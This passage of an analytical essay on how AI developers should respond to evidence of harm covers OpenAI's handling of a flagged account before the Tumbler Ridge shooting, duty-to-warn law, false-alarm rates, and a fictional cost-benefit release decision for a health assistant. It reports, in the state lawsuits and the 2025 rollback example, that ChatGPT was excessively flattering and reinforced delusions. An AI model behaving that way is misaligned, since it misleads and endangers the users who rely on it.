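O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it found it today, because it has made its criteria more flexible. She dates some of this work to "several months" before her letter, so at least part of it probably came before the shooting. If OpenAI had applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, it might have referred this one in time. O'Leary doesn't mention any such check. A developer that lowers its threshold for acting should review its closed cases, starting with the ones its reviewers argued about.

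*OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting from families, survivors, the school district and the provincial government. The plaintiffs claim that two of the employees who reviewed the account believed its owner posed a credible threat of serious harm and recommended telling the authorities. The province alleges that the review team recommended a referral and management refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Some survivors allege that OpenAI knew the account's owner was planning the attack (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). No court had tested any of these claims when the province sued in September.

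OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. In November it asked a federal judge in California to dismiss them all, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. The comparison with books seems a weak answer to the claim that OpenAI should have warned the police. A publisher doesn't know what its readers are planning, whereas OpenAI's staff had read this account and discussed what to do about it.

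### Whether the law requires a warning

American law doesn't usually require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California exception for psychotherapists. It comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. Campus police briefly detained him, but nobody warned her, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a role similar to a therapist's for some of its users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

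Even if a court accepted Stacey's comparison, the victims' anonymity could be a problem. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighborhood, without saying which. He killed a boy within a day. The same court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, partly because he had not threatened a specific person. Similarly, under a later California statute, therapists can be liable for failing to protect someone only if a patient has made a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable" victim.

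That limit makes sense for warnings to victims, because nobody can warn a person they can't find, and a warning to a whole town might only frighten people. It makes much less sense for a call to the police about a suspect whose account the company can see, because the call could protect potential victims even if nobody knows who they are.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed the shooter's conversations, so outsiders can't tell whether anything in them pointed to particular people.

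### What the states say OpenAI knew

Several American states have also sued OpenAI, mostly over what it knew about dangers to its users in general. Florida sued first, in June 2026, alleging that the company knowingly released ChatGPT while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

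Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable, and that the chatbot reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to hurt themselves or others. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that they also accuse OpenAI of failing to disclose risks it knew about. OpenAI answered that no system can be perfect and that it has built age-specific protections that many competitors lack, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). These allegations, too, are still unproven.

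If the states proved their allegations, that would show OpenAI knew some users were in danger and perhaps which groups were, such as teenagers or people losing touch with reality. It wouldn't show that OpenAI knew about any particular person. That may still be enough for a consumer protection claim, since a company can mislead customers about a risk without knowing whom it will hurt. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs claim instead that OpenAI knew about one dangerous user and kept quiet.

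### Arguments for and against reporting users

The best argument for a duty to warn is that the developer may be the only one who knows about the threat. It has already read the conversation, so a referral requires no new monitoring, and a phone call takes little effort. British Columbia argues that a single call to the police could have prevented the shooting. Nobody can be sure of that, since more than seven months passed between the ban and the attack. But the ban alone did little for public safety, because the shooter opened another account and OpenAI told nobody outside the company about the flagged conversations until after the attack.

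On the other side, people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and many people have violent thoughts that they will never act on. If they expect a police visit, some will stop talking to a system that could have calmed them down or sent them to a doctor. Therapists made much the same argument in *Tarasoff*. A company with users worldwide also has to consider which police it is calling, because some governments would welcome reports on their critics.

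A referral can harm the person it concerns, whether or not the suspicion is right. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI passed information about a Brazilian farmer to the FBI, and police then arrested him and accused him of planning to kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. The referral may have saved the boy's life, but the farmer's lawyer says his client is innocent and complains that investigators received only the farmer's messages, not the full conversation.

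A badly designed duty could also lead developers to monitor their users less. If a company is liable for mishandling a flag but not for failing to monitor, its safest legal course is to have fewer flags. A company that is liable for failing to report, but never for a false report, will report almost everyone it flags. A better rule would require reasonable monitoring and careful review of serious cases, protect reviewers who make honest mistakes, and make companies publish how many of their referrals turned out to be wrong.

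Developers can also take less drastic steps than contacting the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company may notify parents who have linked their accounts to a teenager's if it detects signs of acute distress, and describes plans to let adults name a trusted contact. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats with people who seem fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause their accounts if the behavior continues. These steps do less harm than contacting the police when the suspicion is wrong, so they need less evidence.

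### How many alarms are false

Suppose that one user in a million is planning real violence. A detector catches 90% of those users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The chance that a flagged user is a real threat is

(0.9 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0009

or about one in 1,100. As with the earlier detector for signs of psychosis, nearly all the alarms are false because real cases are so rare.

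With a billion users, it would flag 900 real threats and a million harmless users, and miss another 100 threats. Suppose human reviewers then check every flag, keeping 90% of the flagged threats and clearing 99% of the flagged harmless users.

| | Real threats | Harmless users | Chance that a case is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector | 900 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Still suspected after review | 810 | 10,000 | 1 in 13 |

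The review is affordable. At ten minutes a flag, it takes about 167,000 hours, or roughly 80 people working full time for a year.

It also changes whether calling the police is worthwhile. Suppose a police visit prevents a quarter of the attacks, and each attack would have killed one person. Sending every flag to the police would save 225 lives, with about 4,400 visits to harmless people for each life saved. Sending only the reviewed cases would save about 200 lives, with 50 such visits for each. If one in a thousand visits to harmless people left the person seriously injured, the first policy would lead to 1,000 such injuries and the second to ten.

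These numbers are invented, but they show why the base rate is a good reason not to forward raw flags and a much weaker reason to overrule reviewers who want to refer an account. By the time some of OpenAI's staff recommended a referral, the Tumbler Ridge account already stood out from most flagged accounts. To judge the decision fairly, we would need to know how many other accounts had worried them as much and how many of those users went on to hurt somebody, but in hindsight we see only the account that ended in a massacre.

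OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 and that referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. As Rijo points out, the company hasn't said how many users or conversations these came from, how many led to charges, or how the number compares with earlier quarters. The total alone doesn't show whether OpenAI is being very selective or missing most of the dangerous cases.

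### The 737 MAX after the first crash

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused the software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then had to decide whether to keep the 737 MAX in service with a known fault.

Within days, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond. In December its staff estimated that if Boeing never fixed the software, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people, assuming that 99 out of 100 crews reacted correctly. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On March 10, 2019, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, and the United States grounded the plane three days later. A congressional committee made the estimate public in December 2019.

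The FAA's estimate of fifteen crashes covered some 4,800 planes flying for 30 to 45 years. Only about 300 were in service during the four and a half months between the two crashes. If the risk was the same for each plane in each year, the estimate implied only about a 1% chance of another crash in that period, or fewer than two expected deaths. Many officials would think that too few to justify grounding the planes, at a cost of billions of dollars, when a fix was on the way.

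The short-term estimate was much too confident. When the first plane crashed, the fleet had flown for perhaps 150 plane-years. One crash in that time implied a roughly even chance of another before the fix. One crash is weak evidence, and the new instructions to pilots should have helped, so the best estimate was probably somewhere between that and the original estimate. But anything above a few percent would have been alarming. The FAA needed to ask whether the crash had disproved its assumption about pilots, as well as how many crashes that assumption implied.

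AI developers rely on similar assumptions about people. A forecast that few users will act on a chatbot's bad advice is about as hard to check from an office as a forecast that 99 in 100 flight crews will respond correctly to several cockpit alarms at once. When the first injury happens much sooner than the forecast implied, the developer should doubt the forecast before blaming bad luck.

### Waymo and the closed freeway

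On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept carrying passengers on city streets, Fortune reported that month.

In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Restricting the cars over a few incidents in which nobody was injured might therefore seem irrational, especially if some passengers then travel with human drivers instead.

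But the average is weak evidence of how safely the cars handle closed freeways. Closures make up such a tiny share of the miles that the cars could handle them terribly without changing the average much. The people in danger are also a recognizable group, the road workers and police officers behind the cones, and few of them benefit from the rides. The 270 million miles are also too few to establish how often the cars kill people. Americans die on the roads at a little over one per 100 million miles, so we would expect human drivers to cause only about three deaths over that distance.

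The restriction was also narrow and easy to reverse, and it left the service running where the evidence for it was strongest. Since there were no victims, the identified victim effect can't explain the restriction. The regulators responded to a specific failure that could kill someone next time, which is a sensible use of near misses. Banning the cars from city streets as well would have been much harder to defend.

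### Why counts of incidents mislead

Comparing the number of reports about each system is often a misleading way to judge which is more dangerous. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) explains that if reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, or twice as many people may be using them, and the count alone can't show which. Santoro thinks driverless cars are the one area of AI that largely avoids this problem, because companies and regulators record both crashes and miles driven.

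Suppose two chatbots give medical advice.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported injuries | 40 | 10 |
| Medical conversations | 1 billion | 50 million |
| Reported injuries per billion conversations | 40 | 200 |
| Share of injuries that anyone reports | 50% | 10% |
| Actual injuries per billion conversations | 80 | 2,000 |

Chatbot A has four times as many reported injuries as chatbot B, yet B is 25 times as dangerous. Usage figures reveal part of this difference in danger. Finding the rest requires estimating how many injuries go unreported, for example by following up a random sample of users.

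Public databases can't fill this gap. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, has collected more than 1,200 incidents since 2020. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, warns that the database depends on journalists, so it overrepresents dramatic events and doesn't show how common each kind of harm is. An entry can cover one injury or many.

Lawsuits are an even worse measure, because one event can produce many of them. By early September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over harm to users or people around them, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*. Of these, 37 concerned one event, Tumbler Ridge.

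OpenAI has promised to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Outsiders would learn little from these reports unless they included the numbers of users, flags, reviews and referrals, and what happened to the people OpenAI referred.

A developer doesn't always need to know the rate of harm before acting, though. It can help a user who is in danger without knowing how many users it has. And if a single complaint shows that its chatbot tells everyone on a certain drug to double their dose, the developer should fix the answer that day.

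### When to restrict, roll back or withdraw

The evidence a developer needs before responding to harm should depend on how much good the response would prevent the system from doing and how easily the developer could reverse the response.

| Response | Enough evidence to justify it |
|---|---|
| Help or report one user | A trained reviewer thinks the danger is serious and credible |
| Restrict one use or protect one group | A plausible way for people to get hurt, or near misses, even without an injury |
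| Roll back to the previous version | A clearly higher failure rate than before, or a serious new kind of failure |
| Withdraw the system | Too much risk to some group, or more harm than good overall, that no restriction or older version would cure |

OpenAI's 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering illustrates the third row. The company began rolling it back within days, without waiting for proof that it had injured anyone. A developer can't roll back weights that it has published. A rollback also makes sense only if the older version is safer, so the developer has to keep that version ready and know its failure rate.

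Counts of injuries can also trigger a response if the developer compares them with its forecast. Suppose it forecast ten deaths a year from wrong doses, or 2.5 every three months, and seven people died in the first three months. If the forecast was right and the deaths are independent, the chance of seven or more is about 1.4%. That is good reason to investigate at once and restrict advice about doses in the meantime. It isn't strong enough reason to withdraw the system, because a developer that tracks 20 kinds of harm would have about a 25% chance of seeing at least one result that unlikely even if all its forecasts were accurate.

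Withdrawing a useful system can also cause deaths. The medical chatbot from the earlier example saves 300 people a year and kills 100. Taking it offline for a two-week investigation would prevent about four deaths, but about 12 people it would have saved would die. A complete shutdown would save lives on balance only if a newly discovered flaw would otherwise kill more than about eight additional people in those two weeks. If the flaw affects only questions about one drug, the developer can block those questions and keep nearly all the benefit.

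Before imposing a restriction, the developer should write down the conditions for lifting it. Otherwise the developer may give in to commercial pressure and lift it before anyone has fixed the fault, or keep it out of embarrassment long after the fix. The 737 MAX returned to service in the United States after 20 months, once Boeing had changed the software to compare two sensors instead of relying on one and the FAA had required pilots to train for the failure.

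## A release decision worked through with numbers

A fictional company runs a health assistant with 100 million users and has built a new model to replace the assistant's current one. The figures are also fictional, except those from named sources.

Every week, 100,000 of the assistant's conversations are about symptoms that need urgent care. The old model fails to say so in 2,000 of them, and the new model fails to in 1,200. Only one failure in ten delays care, because most people go to hospital anyway or would have waited whatever the assistant said. One delay in 200 is fatal, so there is one death for every 2,000 failures.

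| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per week | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Delays per week | 200 | 120 |
| Deaths per week | 1 | 0.6 |
| Deaths per year | 52 | 31 |

Good advice from the assistant also saves about 15 lives a week, or 780 a year. That is a strong reason to keep the assistant running, but little reason to prefer either model, because the old one gives nearly as much good advice as the new one. Saving those lives also doesn't excuse the company from taking a precaution that would leave the good advice in place.

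Real failure rates may be much higher than these. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots in July 2026 on 50 high-risk questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended less urgent care than doctors thought necessary in 8% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. At an 8% failure rate, the fictional assistant would cause 208 deaths a year.

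But test results depend heavily on which emergencies are in the test. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's health service underestimated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies. A single asthma scenario accounted for 28 of those 33, and the service made no such mistakes in 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as strokes. An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test didn't reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually go. The fictional company would do best to measure its failure rate by replaying its own users' conversations.

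### Breaking the toll down by language

If we count only total deaths, the upgrade looks like an easy decision because it prevents 21 a year. Now suppose 5,000 of the urgent conversations are in a group of related languages that the new model handles badly.

| Failures per week | Urgent conversations | Old model | New model | Old model for the language group, new for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
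| Language group | 5,000 | 200 | 600 | 200 |
| Everyone else | 95,000 | 1,800 | 600 | 600 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Deaths per year | | 52 | 31 | 21 |

With the new model, the language group accounts for 5% of the urgent conversations but half the deaths. Keeping the old model for that group prevents another 10 deaths a year, and the only drawback is having to run two models.

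In a similar real case, Albattra, Bahgat and colleagues (2026), in *HerHealthEval*, gave a small open model extra training on women's health in three languages. Before the training, the model wrongly treated as routine 72% of the English cases that needed a doctor, and the training hardly changed that. In French and Arabic, the figure rose from about 63% to 99.4%. The model's overall accuracy at judging risk in French fell only from 68.5% to 64.6%, so anyone checking only that number could have missed the increase. It happened because the team had mistakenly used English keywords to label translated training text. Correcting the labels brought the error rate in both languages below its starting level.

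The evidence on ChatGPT is less clear. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied 15,555 health conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The share that an AI judge rated high-risk rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, although GPT-5.2 did better in India and Nigeria. These ratings don't measure injuries, and the share may have risen because newer models attempt questions that older ones refused. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a later model misses fewer warning signs, and that the rate of health answers with flagged factual problems fell 71% in two months. It gives no breakdown by language, so answers could have failed to improve for some groups.

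The fictional company should therefore look for the cause and treat the old model as a stopgap. The fix might take very little work. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described the same worrying symptoms to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages. Gemini recommended the emergency room in 30% of its English and Arabic answers and in none of its Hindi or Japanese ones, though it rated the symptoms about equally severe in every language. Adding a sentence saying the patient was in the United States raised the Hindi figure to 73%. Wong tested only one model and one set of symptoms, but an assistant can easily ask users where they are.

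The company also has to check that its software recognizes the language. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) studied messages to an Indian maternal health organization and found that about four in five Hindi messages were in Latin letters, which models handled less well than Hindi script. If half of the language group's messages were in Latin letters and went to the new model by mistake, there would be 200 more failures a week, or five more deaths a year.

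### Pricing the precautions

The company values preventing a death at $13 million, close to the US Department of Transportation's figure of $13.2 million for 2023. Before it spends anything, it should try telling the model how to weigh a missed emergency against a needless trip to hospital. If a missed emergency is *R* times as costly as a needless trip, the model should send someone to hospital whenever the chance of an emergency is above

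1 / (1 + *R*)

A delay costs an average of $65,000 in expected deaths, which is $13 million divided by 200. If a needless trip costs $1,300, *R* is 50 and the model should send people to hospital when the chance of an emergency is above about 2%. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tried such instructions on the emergencies from the ChatGPT Health test. With *R* set to 5 or 10, GPT-5-mini sent roughly 50% more of the true emergencies to hospital, with no increase in needless referrals. On a larger set that included borderline cases, the gain was about 30%, with slightly more needless referrals. Some other models responded less strongly to extreme ratios, so the company would have to test its own model.

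Suppose the company has done this and 800 failures a week remain. For $40 million a year, it can buy a filter that halves them, averting 10.4 deaths. It can also pay people to check each urgent conversation, at $30 each. That costs $156 million a year and removes 80% of the failures that get past the filter.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Deaths averted per year | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
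| Filter | $40 million | 10.4 | $3.8 million |
| Human review of all urgent conversations | $156 million | 8.3 | $19 million |
| Human review for the language group only | $7.8 million | 2.1 | $3.8 million |
| Human review for everyone else | $148 million | 6.2 | $24 million |

The table understates the filter's cost because it leaves out false alarms. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to overstate the urgency of other cases. Suppose the assistant has two million conversations a week about harmless symptoms, the filter triggers advice to go to hospital for 1% of those users, and one in ten of them goes. That makes 104,000 needless trips a year, costing $135 million. The filter would then cost $16.8 million per death averted and fail the test. It is worth its cost only if it raises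 false alarms in fewer than about 0.7% of harmless conversations. The limit should be lower still because crowded emergency departments delay care for other patients, as *CARE-Bench* (2026) points out.

If the filter passes, the company next has to decide whether to add human review. Human review fails a plain cost-benefit test because it costs $19 million per death averted, more than the $13 million benefit. The "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) rule may still require it, because a cost 1.4 times the benefit isn't obviously grossly disproportionate. With a factor of 2, which HSE lists as a rule of thumb for low risks to the public, the company would have to pay up to $26 million per death averted.

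Much of this disagreement disappears once the company calculates the cost of review separately for each group. Review for the language group passes both tests easily, because failures are more than six times as common in that group. Review for everyone else costs $24 million per death averted, which fails the plain test and is only just within the $26 million limit.

The order of the calculation matters too. If the company had considered human review before the filter, review would have passed the plain test, averting 16.6 deaths at $9.4 million each. The filter would then have looked too expensive, at $19 million per death. The company should start with whichever precaution averts deaths most cheaply and then recalculate what the next one adds.

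The estimated cost of review is probably too low, because it assumes that the company can identify the 100,000 urgent conversations, including those the assistant didn't recognize as urgent. If reviewers had to read three conversations to find each urgent one, the cost per death averted would triple, to about $11 million for the language group and $71 million for everyone else.

Reviewers also make mistakes. In a Danish study of out-of-hours phone lines, *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, nurses seriously underestimated the urgency of 3.7% of calls and family doctors 7.3%. Not all of those calls were emergencies, so the study can't confirm or refute the 80% figure. If reviewers caught only 60% of the remaining failures, review for everyone outside the language group would cost $32 million per death averted. Even so, paying for a person to take a second look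 isn't unusual in medicine. About half the patients who use England's urgent-care phone service get one from a clinician, according to Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*.

### One product in three risk regions

With the filter but no reviewers, the assistant would cause about 10 deaths a year. Whether the company has to do more depends on how it expresses that risk.

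| Unit | Chance of death | HSE region |
|---|---|---|
| Average user, per year | 1 in 10 million | Broadly acceptable |
| Average user with one urgent conversation a year | 2 in a million | Tolerable if ALARP |
| User in the language group with 12 urgent conversations a year | 1 in 8,300 | Unacceptable |

HSE (2025) judges individual risk by the people at greatest risk, who are in the bottom row. A manager who wanted to avoid paying for reviewers would quote the top row instead.

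The company therefore can't use cost alone to decide whether to have reviewers for the language group. Reviewers would cut the risk in the bottom row to about one in 42,000, which is within HSE's limit of one in 10,000 but above the stricter cap of one in 100,000 that suits a first release. The assistant should also urge anyone who keeps describing urgent symptoms to see a doctor, however it classifies the latest symptom.

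### The legal and moral standing of each option

| Option | Deaths per year | Law | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model for everyone | 52 | Probably negligent | Wrong, since a safer option costs almost nothing |
| New model for everyone | 31 | Possibly reckless toward the language group | Wrong, for the same reason |
| Old model for the language group, new for the rest | 21 | Probably negligent without the filter | Nobody is worse off than before, but cheap protection is missing |
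| The same, plus the filter | 10 | Probably negligent without reviewers for the language group | A few people still face too much risk |
| The same, plus reviewers for the language group | 8 | Defensible, but ALARP might require more | Defensible to users who gain more than they risk |
| The same, plus reviewers for everyone | 2 | Safest | Defensible, unless the money would save more people elsewhere |

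None of these options would normally count as knowingly killing someone, because no user faces anything close to certain death. Giving everyone the new model carries the most serious legal risk relative to the harm it causes, because the company would have a document showing that failures in one group had tripled and would have ignored a nearly free way to prevent that.

The company can run both models, so it doesn't have to settle the argument between the moral theories. They would disagree more if it could run only one. Giving everyone the new model would add a risk of 40 in a million to each urgent conversation in the language group and remove about 6 in a million from each of the others. On the ex ante view, which compares people one at a time, the language group has the stronger complaint, so the company should keep the old model even though that means 21 more deaths a year. A utilitarian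 would upgrade. Francis probably would too, because the smaller claims are serious enough to add up.

### The decision

The company had fixed its limit of $26 million per death averted before it saw any of these results. Its record could read:

- Release the new model, except to the language group, which keeps the old one until engineers have fixed the fault.
- Add the filter if a trial shows false alarms in fewer than 0.7% of harmless conversations.
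- Hire reviewers for the language group now.
- For three months, review one in ten of the other urgent conversations, at a cost of $3.7 million. Extend review to all of them if the cost per death averted stays below $26 million.
- Expected toll with the filter: about 8 deaths a year, and possibly anywhere from 1 to 80.
- Reopen the decision if failures in any language exceed 4% of urgent conversations.

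A trial makes sense for the fourth item because the margin is small. If reviewers had to read even one extra conversation for every ten urgent ones, the cost would exceed the limit.

### If the weakest guess is wrong by a factor of ten

HSE expects companies to vary their assumptions, especially when they use a cost-benefit analysis to justify refusing a precaution. The weakest assumption here is that one delay in 200 is fatal. The company can count failures and ask users whether they put off going to hospital, but it can rarely tell whether someone who died would have survived with earlier treatment.

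| Share of delays that are fatal | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year, new model for everyone | 3 | 31 | 312 |
| Deaths per year under the decision | 0.8 | 8 | 83 |
| Filter, cost per death averted | $38 million | $3.8 million | $0.4 million |
| Reviewers for the language group, cost per death averted | $38 million | $3.8 million | $0.4 million |
| Reviewers for everyone else, cost per death averted | $240 million | $24 million | $2.4 million |

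Keeping the old model for the language group is right in every column, because it reduces the number of failures however deadly each one is. The case for the paid precautions depends far more on how deadly delays are. If delays are ten times less deadly, preventing deaths wouldn't by itself justify buying any of the precautions, though preventing nonfatal injuries might still justify the filter. If delays are ten times deadlier, the company should buy all of them. Even with reviewers, the user with 12 urgent conversations a year would then face a risk of one in 4,200, and the company would have to send such people to a nurse instead.

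The assumption that one in 200 delays is fatal can't change whether the assistant does more good than harm. At that rate, saving 15 lives a week means preventing about 3,000 delays. If delays are less deadly than the company thinks, good advice saves fewer people and bad advice kills fewer, in the same proportion.

The share of failures that delay care affects the harm but not the benefit. If every failure caused a delay, instead of one in ten, the new model would cause 1,200 delays a week and still prevent 3,000. But in the language group, even the old model would cause 200 delays and prevent only about 150. The company should ask users in that group what they did after each failure it finds. If most of them stayed at home, it should stop giving advice on urgent symptoms in those languages until the filter and the reviewers are in place.
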